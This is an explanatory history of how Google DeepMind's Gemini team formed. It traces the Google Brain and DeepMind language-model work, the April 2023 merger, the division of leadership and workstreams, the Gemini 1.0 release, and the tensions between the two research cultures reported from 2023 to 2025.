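# The formation of Google DeepMind's Gemini team

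## Two separate AI laboratories and the decision to build one model

Gemini is a family of AI models that Google uses in its chatbot of the same name, in Search and in many other products. The models are multimodal, meaning that one model handles text, images, audio and video. Google DeepMind develops the models. Google formed this research unit on 20 April 2023 by merging two laboratories it already owned, Google Brain in California and DeepMind in London. The laboratories had been building large language models separately, each with its own share of Google's computers. Gemini was the first they built together, and they started on it before the merger.

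### Google Brain and DeepMind

Google Brain developed within Google as part of Google Research, with its main base in Mountain View. Jeff Dean, one of Google's early engineers and a co-founder of the group, had written an undergraduate thesis in 1990 on training neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting large sets of numbers) on many processors at once, but computers were then too weak for the idea to be of much use. He recalled in February 2026 on an episode of the Latent Space podcast, *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, that he took it up again at Google in late 2011. The group worked on making networks larger by spreading the training over many machines.

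Oriol Vinyals joined early, after Dean phoned him in about 2012 to persuade him. Vinyals remembers the team crowded into a single 30-person office, according to The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, an unofficial transcript of a May 2026 conversation. He later moved to DeepMind, and when he and Dean became Gemini's first technical co-leads, they had known each other for a decade. Brain's most influential work was the Transformer, a 2017 network design that underlies nearly all of today's language models.

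Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014. The magazine account *DeepMind and Google* gives the price as $600 million. Dean was in the group that flew over to inspect the company, which then had 55 or 60 people. The visitors sat through 13 half-hour talks in a row before Dean asked Koray Kavukcuoglu, a DeepMind researcher, to show him the code.

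Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms of DeepMind's sale to Google, under which the lab was to operate as a separate entity. DeepMind made its reputation with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward. Its best-known systems were AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's strongest players at the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. According to Silicon UK's *Alphabet To Merge AI Units Deepmind And Google Brain*, DeepMind sought still more independence for several years and reportedly failed to get it in 2021, while Google was pressing it to turn its research into products.

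### Two sets of language models

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. Researchers measure its size in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and its training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021) announced Gopher, DeepMind's first very large language model, on 8 December 2021. Gopher had 280 billion parameters, and DeepMind had trained it on 300 billion tokens.

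Its successor, Chinchilla, came out of a question about budgets. A laboratory usually knows in advance how many chips it has and for how long, and it can afford to train its largest model only once. A training run costs roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, so a fixed budget forces a choice between a bigger model and more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes to find the best balance. One of their three methods was to fit the final prediction error with the formula

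L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

in which E is the error that even an ideal model would make, the second term is the penalty for a model that is too small, and the third is the penalty for too little training. They then looked for the N and D that made L smallest for a given budget. All three methods gave about the same answer: parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. Earlier work at OpenAI had recommended that a laboratory with ten times the compute build a model 5.5 times larger and feed it only 1.8 times the text. Under the new rule, both would grow a little over threefold.

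DeepMind tested that rule with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens with the same amount of compute. It beat Gopher on a large range of tasks and averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, more than seven points higher than Gopher. It also took much less compute to run. Vinyals was among the researchers. In the same year, DeepMind followed Chinchilla with Flamingo, which took images, video and text as input and produced text.

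Google's own main line of language models was PaLM, short for Pathways Language Model. It came out in 2022 with 540 billion parameters (*Survey of different Large Language Model Architectures*, 2024), nearly eight times as many as Chinchilla. Pathways was an older and wider project. Dean described its aim as a single model that could do many things, take in every kind of data, and be "sparse", using only the parts needed for each task. PaLM was trained with the Pathways software but was a long way from that aim, since it handled only text and used all its parameters every time. PaLM-E combined PaLM with a 22-billion-parameter image model for use in robotics. PaLM 2, released in the second quarter of 2023, was better than PaLM at mathematics, code and languages other than English. It also had fewer parameters, in line with the direction Hoffmann and colleagues had suggested a year earlier.

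The two labs' work overlapped, since each had a very large text model and a second project that added vision to a language model. According to Dean, the research teams "weren't really collaborating", and the eight-hour time difference between London and California made collaboration harder.

### Compute by quota

Training one model of this size takes thousands of chips for weeks. In Brain's early years, researchers could get more machines by asking. Vinyals recalls that when he told Dean the processors had run out, Dean went to an internal site and changed a number, doubling the team's capacity. As demand grew, Brain had to ration its chips.

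The best-known criticism of the rationing comes from David Luan, who worked at both companies. He ran engineering at OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the GPT models, then led Google's language-model work for a year and co-led Brain, and left to start the company Adept in January 2022. In a March 2024 podcast interview, Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, he described Brain's "credit marketplace", in which researchers spent credits on chips at prices that moved with supply and demand. This suited small experiments, but anyone who wanted a giant run first had to persuade some 19 or 20 colleagues to pause projects they believed in too. OpenAI, by contrast, put its resources behind a few large bets. Luan thought Google would have won if it had simply given half of its TPUs, the AI chips it designs itself, to Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer who was already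 talking about trillion-parameter models in 2017.

Luan is not a neutral source, since his account attributes OpenAI's success to the focus of a team he had helped to build. His account also ends at about the end of 2021. PaLM, which appeared the following year, shows that Google could free enough machines for a very large training run when it chose to, so the quotas made scaling harder but did not prevent it.

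When a Latent Space host put the criticism to Dean in February 2026, he said he would "somewhat agree", then described a different problem. Luan had been talking about individual researchers inside Brain, while Dean talked about whole teams: one in Brain working on language models, others in Brain and elsewhere in Google Research working on multimodal models, and DeepMind with Chinchilla and Flamingo. The company was splitting both its chips and its best people among them. Ending the credit system would have made it easier for Brain to train one big model, but DeepMind would still have been training another.

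### How the joint project began

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Its success alarmed Google, whose management reportedly declared a "code red", according to The Next Web. Google announced a rival chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and opened it to the public on 21 March, running it on a lightweight version of an older model called LaMDA. By then OpenAI had released GPT-4, a stronger model than the one ChatGPT had started with.

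Dean told Latent Space that he then wrote a memo saying "we were being stupid by fragmenting our resources" and proposing a single effort to train one model that would be multimodal from the start. "That was the origin of the Gemini effort," he said, adding that the memo had worked. He described it as one page long in that interview and half a page in a conversation three months later, where he also suggested that Google should release the memo. Until Google does, nobody outside the company can tell whether Dean wrote it before ChatGPT's release or in response to it.

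In March 2023, Jon Victor and Amir Efrati of The Information gave a less harmonious account of the joint project, under a headline about Google and DeepMind pausing their grudges to chase OpenAI. According to the summary in The Decoder's *Gemini*, each laboratory had wanted to develop its own competitor to GPT-4, and each competitor would have needed an enormous amount of computing power. A person familiar with the situation said the two had "little choice but to work together". A second summary, Ynetnews' *AI wars*, mentions years of hostility, with disagreements mostly over ethical oversight. The Information also reported that Dean himself was writing code for the project, that the model was to have a trillion parameters, and that training it would take tens of thousands of TPUs.

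These accounts agree that there was not enough compute for two models on the scale of GPT-4. They also fit together fairly well. Dean could make the technical case for one model, but a memo from a leader on Google's side could not by itself commit DeepMind, which had guarded its independence since Google bought it. The shortage that The Information described gave DeepMind its own reason to join.

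The accounts differ over how willingly the laboratories came together. Dean recalls that he called the division silly and the company acted. Kavukcuoglu, who had been at DeepMind throughout, likewise remembers both organisations moving with urgency once it became clear that the work needed a focused operation. The Information's source described two rivals that would each have preferred to work alone. Dean and Kavukcuoglu were there and spoke under their own names, but they spoke three years later, at a Google event, when Gemini had become a success that both could take credit for. The Information published within weeks of the events but relied on an unnamed source whose position and motives outsiders cannot judge. Both accounts may well be true, since Dean could have been arguing for a single model while many of his colleagues in both laboratories still hoped to build their own.

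The start of the project is easier to date than the memo. Vinyals puts it in "early 2023", and The Information reported in March that the project had begun in recent weeks. The Decoder's summary adds that this came after Bard had failed to keep up with ChatGPT, which can be only partly right. The project was already some weeks old in March, and Bard did not open to the public until the 21st of that month, so Bard's public reception cannot have prompted it. ChatGPT's success is the more likely cause.

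Brain and DeepMind staff were working on Gemini by March 2023, while they still belonged to separate organisations. The merger that April put the existing project under common management. In a later post about the Gemini name, however, Google (2024) described the merger first and then called a series of multimodal models the first mission that the new team set out to launch. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, also spoke of those models as still to come when he announced the merger.

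### The name

The project's first working title was "Titan", after Saturn's largest moon. Dean was not fond of it, but it made him think of other space-related names, and he proposed "Gemini" in a comment on a document the team was writing together. The word is Latin for "twins". According to The Decoder's *How Google's Gemini AI model got its name* (2023), Dean said in December 2023 that the twins were the Brain team that worked on language models such as PaLM and the DeepMind team behind Chinchilla.

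He also liked the link to NASA's Project Gemini, the programme of two-person flights that came between the first American crewed missions and the Apollo landings on the Moon. Vinyals was sold on the name at once, because the effort of training a large language model reminded him of launching a rocket. (NASA's Gemini capsules, as it happens, went up on Titan rockets.)

The Information was already calling the project Gemini in March 2023, before Google announced on 20 April that the two laboratories would merge. The twins in the name were therefore two teams that had agreed to build a model together but still worked for separate laboratories. These dates do not quite fit the common explanation, also given in the same Decoder article, that the name refers to the merger.

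## How the team was assembled and led, April to December 2023

### The appointments of 20 April

In *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis told employees on 20 April 2023 that the Brain team would leave Google Research and join DeepMind in a new unit. Pichai, who wrote the main message, expected a single team using Google's computers to "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". He made Hassabis its chief executive, responsible for the company's most capable general AI systems.

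Dean became Google's chief scientist, serving both Google Research and Google DeepMind. He reported to Pichai, not to Hassabis. Pichai asked him to help Hassabis set the direction of research and to lead the company's "most critical and strategic technical projects" in AI, beginning with a series of multimodal models that Pichai did not name but that were Gemini. James Manyika, a senior vice-president who already ran Google's Technology & Society teams, took over the rest of Google Research, including its work on algorithms, privacy, quantum computing, health and responsible AI.

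Hassabis (2023) named more of the unit's leaders in a separate message to his staff, *Announcing Google DeepMind*. Eli Collins joined his leadership team as vice-president of product. Zoubin Ghahramani, until then a leader of Google Brain, joined the research leadership and reported to Kavukcuoglu. Kavukcuoglu would also lead a new Scientific Board overseeing the unit's research. Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Legg from DeepMind, and Dean and Ghahramani from Google, would choose the board's members from across the merged organisations. Hassabis added that he, Pichai, Dean and Manyika had been coordinating their efforts "over recent months", which is consistent with a joint project that predated the merger.

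Formally, DeepMind's leaders took over management of the combined laboratory, and Dean, Brain's best-known figure, got a senior post beside it. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) cites two unnamed people who said that Dean, who had been leading Google's AI research, was moving out of management and would no longer oversee large teams. Pichai had called the new role "elevated". Both descriptions can be right, since Dean now answered directly to the chief executive and headed Google's most important AI projects, but without a large staff.

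Alphabet, Google's parent company, was already drawing DeepMind closer before it announced the merger. Alba and Love also pointed out that in February 2023, two months before the announcement, Alphabet had said it would stop counting DeepMind among its "Other Bets", the category for ventures with less immediate impact, and count it as a corporate cost instead.

Manyika and Dean (2023) were using their new titles within weeks, signing *Google Research at I/O 2023* with them on 25 May. Dean, Hassabis and Manyika (2023) used the same titles when they signed *2023*, a review of the year, on 22 December. The integration took longer, and Hassabis told the newsletter Big Technology that the merger had occupied much of his previous year. He said the size of projects such as Gemini, in people and compute, was part of the reason for the merger.

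### Gemini at Google I/O

Pichai first named Gemini in public on 10 May 2023, twenty days after the merger, at Google I/O, the company's annual developer conference. Gemini took up only a few sentences of the keynote, which was mostly about products that Google could release soon. The main model presented that day was PaLM 2, which Google was putting into more than 25 products and features, including Bard.

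In the keynote text that Google (2023) published, Pichai said that Google DeepMind was building more capable systems, including "our next-generation foundation model, Gemini, which is still in training". (A foundation model is a general model that a company adapts to many uses.) He said Gemini was meant to be multimodal from the ground up, to work efficiently with tools and other programs, and to leave room for later additions such as memory and planning. He said the team was already seeing multimodal abilities that earlier models lacked, but gave no figures. He also said Google would release Gemini in several sizes once it had fine-tuned the model and "rigorously tested" it for safety, but he did not give a date.

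Building "from the ground up" was a real change from how DeepMind had worked a year earlier. In *Flamingo*, Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022) combined two already trained models, an image-recognition network and a Chinchilla language model, and froze both so that further training could not alter them. A small module turned each image or video into 64 visual tokens, and new layers between those of the language model let it use these tokens while predicting text. Each new layer's output was multiplied by tanh(α), where α is a learned number that starts at zero. Because tanh(0) is zero, the combined system initially behaved exactly like the original language model, then gradually learned to use images.

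Given 32 examples of a task, Flamingo beat the best specialised systems on 6 of 16 tests. But its language model was frozen and learned nothing from images. The Gemini team trained one network on text, images, audio and video together. Specialists in each kind of data could therefore no longer build their own component and join it on later, and had to agree on a single design and share a single training run.

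### Who led what

Google published the division of labour in the Gemini Team's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), whose first full version dates from 19 December 2023. The list at the end has 941 names:

| Role | People | Google's definition, in short |
|---|---|---|
| Program lead | 2 | Responsible for the organisation of the project |
| Overall technical lead | 2 | Responsible for its technical direction |
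| Lead or co-lead of a workstream | 36 | Responsible for a sub-team throughout the project |
| Core contributor | 418 | Had significant impact throughout the project |
| Contributor | 483 | Contributed and was partially involved |

More than half of these people were only partly involved, so the total is not a headcount of the Gemini team. Many worked outside Google DeepMind, in Google Research, Cloud, Labs and other divisions. The core contributors include Jack Rae, first author of the Gopher paper; Aakanksha Chowdhery, first author of the PaLM paper; and Google co-founder Sergey Brin.

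Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu were the program leads. Dean and Vinyals were the overall technical leads and were credited with equal contributions. Three of the four had come from DeepMind, but the two technical leads came from different laboratories. Dean directed the technical work while others ran the organisation, which supports what Bloomberg's sources had said in April. Neither Pichai nor Hassabis had mentioned Vinyals in the April messages. Vinyals recalled three years later, in the conversation published by The Transcript Desk, that it was exciting to be given so much compute and responsibility. He and Dean led the technical work as a pair until Noam Shazeer joined them.

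There were 16 workstreams under these four. Some covered the main training run: text, vision, audio, data, infrastructure, and the shared codebase. Others turned the trained network into a usable assistant. These included fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples; instruction tuning, which teaches a model to do what a user asks; and human data, which handled the examples and ratings that people supply for this work. There were also workstreams for reinforcement learning, safety, tool use, evaluation, product, operations, and "ecosystem".

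Operations had the most leads, with five. Infrastructure and the codebase had four each, and text had three. Thirteen of the 36 leads therefore worked on coordination, machines and shared software, which suggests that much of the work was getting so many people and chips to function as one project.

A later revision of the technical report lists 34 workstream leads. Nobody had left the credits, but Google had moved two people to other roles. Yonghui Wu, a co-lead for text, joined the overall technical leads of the Gemini app, and Slav Petrov, a co-lead for fine-tuning, took a new position as overall lead for post-training, the stage that follows the main training run. The revision also added many people who led work on the app.

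### Pairs from the two laboratories

Author lists from earlier papers give a rough idea of where the workstream leads came from. The relevant DeepMind papers are those on Gopher (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, *Scaling Language Models*, 2021), Chinchilla (Hoffmann and colleagues), Flamingo, and AlphaGo (2016). The relevant Google papers are those on PaLM 2, the image-and-text models CoCa and PaLI, the Universal Speech Model, the Pathways software, and GSPMD, a program that splits a large model across many chips.

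| Workstream | On an earlier DeepMind paper | On an earlier Google paper | Other leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Sebastian Borgeaud (Gopher, Chinchilla, Flamingo) | Rohan Anil (PaLM 2), Yonghui Wu (CoCa) | |
| Vision | Jean-Baptiste Alayrac (Flamingo) | Jiahui Yu (CoCa), Radu Soricut (PaLI) | |
| Data | Katie Millican (Gopher, Chinchilla, Flamingo) | Andrew Dai (PaLM 2) | Anja Hauth |
| Evaluation | Angeliki Lazaridou (Gopher) | Orhan Firat (PaLM 2) | |
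| Infrastructure | Tom Hennigan (Gopher, Chinchilla) | Paul Barham, Michael Isard (Pathways) | James Molloy |
| Codebase | Malcolm Reynolds (Flamingo) | Yuanzhong Xu (GSPMD) | Benjamin Lee, Fabio Viola |
| Fine-tuning | David Silver (AlphaGo) | Slav Petrov (PaLM 2) | |
| Reinforcement learning | Ioannis Antonoglou, Julian Schrittwieser (AlphaGo) | | |
| Audio | | Johan Schalkwyk (Universal Speech Model) | |
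| Human data | Amelia Glaese (Gopher) | | |
| Instruction tuning | | Melvin Johnson (PaLM 2) | |

Text, evaluation, vision, data, infrastructure, the codebase and fine-tuning each had leads from both sides. But both leads for reinforcement learning, DeepMind's speciality, had worked on AlphaGo, and the only audio lead came from Google's speech research. Human data and instruction tuning had one lead each, from opposite sides. Google seems to have split the posts between the laboratories where both had experience and otherwise given them to whichever had more. This is a guess from the names; neither Pichai nor Hassabis announced such a rule in April.

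Authorship only suggests where someone worked, because people moved between the laboratories, as Vinyals had done years before. It also does not show how much each person contributed to a paper. The Google column covers more than Google Brain, because other groups in Google Research worked on speech and images.

The methods also came from both laboratories, and they are firmer evidence than the names. To decide how much text to train its largest models on, the Gemini team used the approach of Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who had studied how to make the best use of a fixed amount of computation. For vision it drew on Flamingo, CoCa and PaLI, and each of the three vision leads had worked on one of these. The team trained the models with Google's Pathways and JAX software. DeepMind's researchers already knew JAX, since Rae and colleagues had used it to train Gopher on TPUs, the Google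 chips for which the two laboratories had been competing.

Infrastructure needed its four leads because the team trained its largest model, Gemini Ultra, on TPUs in several data centres at once. Google's own network connected the chips, which were in groups of 4,096. With so many chips, some were always failing. The usual remedy is to save the model to storage at intervals and go back to the last saved copy after a failure, but at this scale that would have wasted too much time. The team instead kept spare copies of the model in the chips' memory and restarted from an intact one. The share of time that the largest training job spent on useful new work rose from 85% to 97%. Other faults corrupted calculations without any error message, and the team expected one to affect training every week or two. To find the faulty chip, it repeated calculations exactly and looked for results that differed.

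### Where safety sat

Safety was one of the 16 workstreams and had a single lead, Jilin Chen. The five others with a single lead were audio, instruction tuning, human data, ecosystem and product. In the list, which Google did not rank, safety comes between human data and tool use, among the work that follows the main training run.

The number of leads is a poor measure of the safety effort. At least five core contributors, Toby Shevlane, Mary Phuong, Allan Dafoe, Will Hawkins and Vijay Bolina, also co-wrote a 2023 paper on testing models for extreme risks. Some of the safety work was done outside the laboratory, because Pichai had left responsible AI with Google Research in April. The list shows that none of the four people at the top had safety as a main responsibility, but not whether Chen or anyone else in the safety team could delay a release.

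### The release of Gemini 1.0

Google released Gemini 1.0 on 6 December 2023, seven and a half months after the merger. In *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023), Pichai called the models the first realisation of the vision behind Google DeepMind. Hassabis wrote his part "on behalf of the Gemini team" and thanked colleagues at Google Research.

Gemini came in three sizes: Ultra for the most complex tasks, Pro for cheaper and faster general use, and Nano for phones. The team made Nano by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, and reported that its two versions had 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters. The team did not publish Ultra's size, so The Information's March report of a trillion-parameter model remained unconfirmed.

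Google said that Ultra beat the best earlier results on 30 of 32 standard tests. Ultra's headline score of 90.0% on MMLU, just above the 89.8% estimated for human experts, came from a new way of taking the test. The model worked through each question 32 times. If enough of its answers agreed, the most common one counted; if not, the model answered again without written reasoning. This method raised Ultra's score from 84.0% to 90.0% and the score of OpenAI's GPT-4 from 84.2% to 87.3%. In the usual version of the test, in which a model sees five worked examples and answers once, Ultra scored 83.7% and GPT-4 86.4%. The Gemini Team published both sets of results. Google had caught up with GPT-4, but its lead on MMLU depended on the method.

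Google switched Bard to a version of Pro on the day of the release, in English and in more than 170 countries and territories. It also put Nano in the Pixel 8 Pro phone, and outside developers could use Pro from 13 December. The aims Pichai had listed in May included multimodality, planning and memory. The models were multimodal from the start, but he and Hassabis still described planning and memory as goals for future versions.

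They wrote that Gemini had been through the most comprehensive safety evaluations of any Google model so far, including tests for bias and toxicity. The company had also researched whether the models could help with cyberattacks, persuade people or act autonomously, and had brought in outside experts to look for problems its own tests missed. Google published Ultra's scores in December but held the model back while outside testers finished trying to provoke harmful behaviour and the team refined it further. Selected customers, developers and safety experts would try it first, before general access for developers and businesses early in 2024.

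## Reported tensions between the two research cultures, 2023 to 2025

Within weeks of the merger, journalists were predicting trouble between the two laboratories. Over the next two years, several publications reported friction, mostly citing employees who asked for anonymity. The leaders spoke on the record, as did Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher from Google Brain who left in March 2025 and gave the merger as a reason.

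### Two research philosophies

In a newsletter published before Gemini's release, Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information wrote that the models came from the "forced marriage" of two teams with "diverging and sometimes conflicting philosophies and histories". The phrase was her own, not one she attributed to an employee, and it came in an opening that played on the two-faced reputation of people born under Gemini.

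In the summer of 2023, Hassabis told Patel, the editor of The Verge, in the interview *Inside Google's big AI shuffle* that the two cultures had been "quite different". He said DeepMind's task had been to advance general AI and science, while Brain was "a bit closer to product". When Patel later asked about reports of a culture clash, Hassabis said the cultures were "a lot more similar" than outsiders had reported and that the merger had been "surprisingly smooth and pleasant".

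Hassabis's evidence was mostly about the quality of the researchers. While planning the merger, the leaders had listed each group's ten biggest breakthroughs, and he thought the two lists covered 80–90% of the advances behind the modern AI industry. But researchers can admire each other's work and still disagree about how to choose and run a project. Hassabis was also speaking only a couple of months after the merger. When Patel noticed that he kept saying "both teams", Hassabis insisted that they were one "super unit" but added that the new culture and structure were still taking shape.

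Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Hassabis for more than 30 hours for his biography *The Infinity Machine* (2026), says the two laboratories differed in how they ran large projects. DeepMind used "strike teams", a method from video game development, where Hassabis had worked before. Researchers explored freely until the leaders judged that a goal was within reach. The leaders then stopped the open-ended work and moved everyone onto one shared codebase, as they had done for AlphaGo and AlphaFold. Brain had no equivalent, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), a summary of an interview with him. Mallaby said on the unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 655* (2026) that DeepMind had "imposed" the method on a Mountain View team that was "much more bottom-up". He credited the method with the success of Gemini 3, the model that overtook OpenAI's in November 2025.

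Of these accounts, this one comes closest to describing a concrete dispute over code or tools, but it is only partly convincing. Brain's credit marketplace for chips fits the idea that Brain worked from the bottom up, but training a model as large as PaLM requires central direction. Gemini's training software also came from Google's side. Mallaby relied mainly on the man whose method he was praising.

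Kavukcuoglu, who also came from DeepMind, did not credit either laboratory. In the conversation published by The Transcript Desk, he said that AI research had been more academic ten years earlier, and that exploration had mattered more than how teams were organised. He said both organisations had to change as projects grew.

The laboratories had also disagreed about engineering. A book review on the forum LessWrong quotes a passage from Mallaby's biography in which Hassabis and his colleagues dismiss OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence". The reviewer concludes that DeepMind underestimated the benefits of scale around 2019 and fell behind for a while. Brain had pursued scale from the start. The disagreement had narrowed by 2022, when DeepMind was itself studying scale closely with Chinchilla.

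### Managers and sought-after researchers

In May 2023 The Verge's *Google is gearing up for a big culture clash*, an extract from its Command Line newsletter, called the reorganisation a test of whether power at Google lay with executives who wanted to release AI products quickly and consolidate the work, or with highly paid researchers whom competing firms were trying to hire. The article was a forecast and did not describe any particular quarrel.

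Patel asked Hassabis how he had reacted when Pichai came to him with the decision. "It wasn't like that," Hassabis said. He described a long discussion among Pichai and the leaders of the groups concerned, covering the maturity of the technology, the products it made possible and the computers it needed. His answer suggests that the heads of the laboratories had a say in the merger, but it reveals little about the researchers below them.

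Management got its way on the direction of the work, since both laboratories put their people and chips into one model. The researchers' power lay mostly in their ability to leave. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), an unnamed DeepMind engineer described large retention and equity bonuses for some staff. Google had also improved pay earlier, while Meta was making aggressive offers to AI researchers. A Google spokesperson replied that people regularly moved between technology companies. Negotiating a higher salary did not necessarily let a researcher change what the laboratory worked on.

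### London and California

Five in the afternoon in London is nine in the morning in Mountain View, so ordinary office hours at the two sites do not overlap. The lack of overlap mattered more once both sites had to agree on a single training run. Pairing workstream leads from the two laboratories probably led to more calls between the sites.

Three years after the merger, Dean called it "organizationally complicated" and said that having large teams eight hours apart was "never a recipe for easy collaboration". But he had been certain that it was right, and he thought Google had since built one unified team. Kavukcuoglu agreed that bringing two organisations together "is never easy", but said everyone had seen that the moment was right. He called Gemini "the fruit of that collaboration".

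The time difference was also hard on Hassabis, who stayed in London. He used to do some of his most satisfying work between midnight and 3 a.m., reading papers and thinking. *The Future According to Google* (McCracken, 2024) reports that by the winter of 2024–25, much of his team was in Silicon Valley and there were demands on his time even during those hours.

Some employees still felt that Hassabis was too far away. One engineer told Nolan that they had never seen Hassabis walk around the office "in the Gemini area", and compared him unfavourably with Sergey Brin, who had come out of retirement and was "incredibly hands-on". A former employee described Hassabis as "known but not seen". Google replied that he covered both time zones, was often in the London office and regularly visited Mountain View. Both accounts can be true, because a chief executive who divides his time between two sites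 will be away from each for long stretches.

### DeepMind's loss of autonomy

Until 2023 DeepMind had Google's money and chips and, as Sifted put it, "the freedom to conduct blue sky research", though its leaders had wanted even more independence. The fullest account is Dastin's (2025) *Google's top AI executive seeks the profound over profits and the 'prosaic'*, a Reuters special report based on interviews with more than 30 current and former DeepMind employees and investors, and dozens of other people in the industry.

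When Google reorganised under Alphabet in 2015, Hassabis wanted DeepMind to become a standalone company, three people told Reuters. Alphabet executives including Ruth Porat, later its president, opposed this. They argued that AI was too important to give up and that DeepMind's only customer was Google. At a staff retreat in Scotland in 2017, Hassabis and other leaders still told employees that they planned to break away. Google replied that DeepMind had looked for the structure that best suited its goals, which "naturally" changed over time.

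The argument over DeepMind's autonomy was at least eight years old when the merger settled it. Hassabis publicly played down the loss of autonomy. He told Patel that DeepMind had never been like Alphabet's other ventures, which had to build businesses outside Google, because a DeepMind team already worked on Google's products and had contributed to hundreds of launches. He also said the merged laboratory would "retain some latitude" to choose its own methods.

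Anonymous insiders, however, told The Information that Hassabis was "deeply frustrated" by the merger and by Google's commercial focus, and that he had considered leaving before the merger happened, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Demis Hassabis reportedly 'deeply frustrated' by Google AI Deepmind merger*. The summary is undated, but it mentions Sora, the video model OpenAI announced in February 2024, so it was written then or later. It includes no reply from Hassabis or Google. The same insiders said he had made organisational changes to restore the importance of pure research, which, if true, suggests he had kept enough authority to push back.

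Brain's researchers also lost independence. Carlini wrote that "Brain merged into DeepMind" and complained about DeepMind's leaders. Mallaby also describes DeepMind imposing its methods in California. Yet London engineers told Nolan of a constant "background pressure" to move work to Mountain View. Google disputed this. People on each side felt, with some reason, that the other had taken over. DeepMind's managers ran the combined laboratory, but it now belonged to Google and had to serve Google's products.

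### Limits on publishing

Carlini gave the most specific first-hand complaint. He studies how attackers can fool AI systems or extract data from them, a field called adversarial machine learning, and had joined Brain in 2018 straight after his PhD. In Carlini (2025), *Career Update*, he wrote that he was leaving for Anthropic, a rival AI company, and that he no longer believed DeepMind's leadership supported "high-impact security and privacy research".

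He believed that research on security flaws should be open by default, because the field still has so much to learn, and that papers should be written for scientists, without the gloss of a press release or the hedging of a legal document. He said the leadership shared neither view. He also said that getting papers approved had become "considerably more difficult" since he started, and that his steady output was misleading because he had managed it only by forcing his way through "regardless of what the rules say". He praised his colleagues and immediate managers and criticized only the people at the top.

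Carlini kept the details of his internal complaints private, so outsiders cannot tell which papers met resistance or what reasons the reviewers gave. It is also unclear whether the merger made approval harder. He wrote that approval had become harder "over the past several years", but the merger was then less than two years old, so Google may have begun to tighten its rules while Brain was still separate.

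It had a commercial reason to do so, since OpenAI had built ChatGPT on Brain's openly published Transformer. DeepMind also had a strong tradition of publishing, and in 2023 Hassabis was still citing its more than 20 papers in *Nature* and *Science* as proof of success. The merger is therefore hard to describe as a secretive laboratory taking over an open one.

Carlini's new employer, Anthropic, also keeps some research secret. He wrote that it does not publish its work on training better models and designing products, and he did not object to that. He was drawn by its willingness to publish safety research, though he admitted that he had received special assurances and did not know whether others could get the same. He was therefore criticising Google DeepMind's choice of which research to publish and which to keep as trade secrets, a choice that every leading AI company had to make by 2025.

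### From research to products

By 2024 the complaints were more about pressure than philosophy. *Google DeepMind Shifts From Research Lab to AI Product Factory* (Bloomberg Law, 17 June 2024) drew on Bloomberg Businessweek's interviews with about two dozen Google employees. According to PYMNTS's summary, *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products*, some researchers were frustrated at having to follow guidelines they felt had been imposed from above. Two people said the pressure was causing fatigue, which a series of problems with Gemini had made worse.

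Google had just had an especially public failure with AI Overviews, which answers some searches with text written by Google's AI. Soon after its launch on 14 May, the feature was giving people embarrassing advice. Hassabis told Bloomberg that generative AI was "different from normal technology products" because the underlying technology behaved differently, and called the experience "an interesting learning curve for all of us". He explained the mistakes but did not address the tiredness.

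Accounts differ on how much Hassabis cared about products. Dastin reported that in earlier years Hassabis had given little priority to a DeepMind project on financial trading. The project began with talks with the asset manager BlackRock and had more than 20 researchers and engineers, but one person said it "fizzled out". Google declined to comment on the BlackRock project and said its teams constantly reviewed their priorities. British filings show that DeepMind took in more than $7.8 billion in the five years to 2024, all from other parts of Google.

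Those examples mostly concern the years before the merger, and the same report gives evidence that Hassabis had changed. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, said that he cared about the long term but was "delivering on the short term". Nano Banana, an image editor the laboratory released in August 2025, brought 13 million new users to the Gemini app in four days that September. Hassabis also told Mallaby several times that building Gemini no longer distracted from research into artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human mental abilities), because the next language model was itself the scientific progress.

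Hassabis described the change with some enthusiasm in April 2026. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* (2026) quotes him as saying the laboratory had needed to "be scrappier, be faster, ship things really quickly". He said employees with 20 or 30 years' experience had told him it was the most intense environment they had seen. His account fits rather well with what Bloomberg's sources had said two years earlier, though he presented the intensity as an achievement.

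### How much of this came from the merger

The merger made the time difference a daily problem and brought the change of management that Carlini objected to. Without it, Brain's researchers would have stayed in Google Research, and those in California would not have needed agreement from colleagues in London on how to train a model. The merger also ended DeepMind's separate status, although Alphabet was already drawing the laboratory closer and might have ended that status anyway, more slowly.

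Even without the merger, the two laboratories would have faced the same pressure to release products and catch up with OpenAI, and each would have had less compute. Burnout is also poor evidence of a culture clash. An engineer who told Nolan about working 60-hour weeks blamed the race with other companies and the feeling of always needing to catch up. Still, the causes are not fully separable, because Google merged the laboratories in response to that race, so competition also caused some of the strain of the merger.

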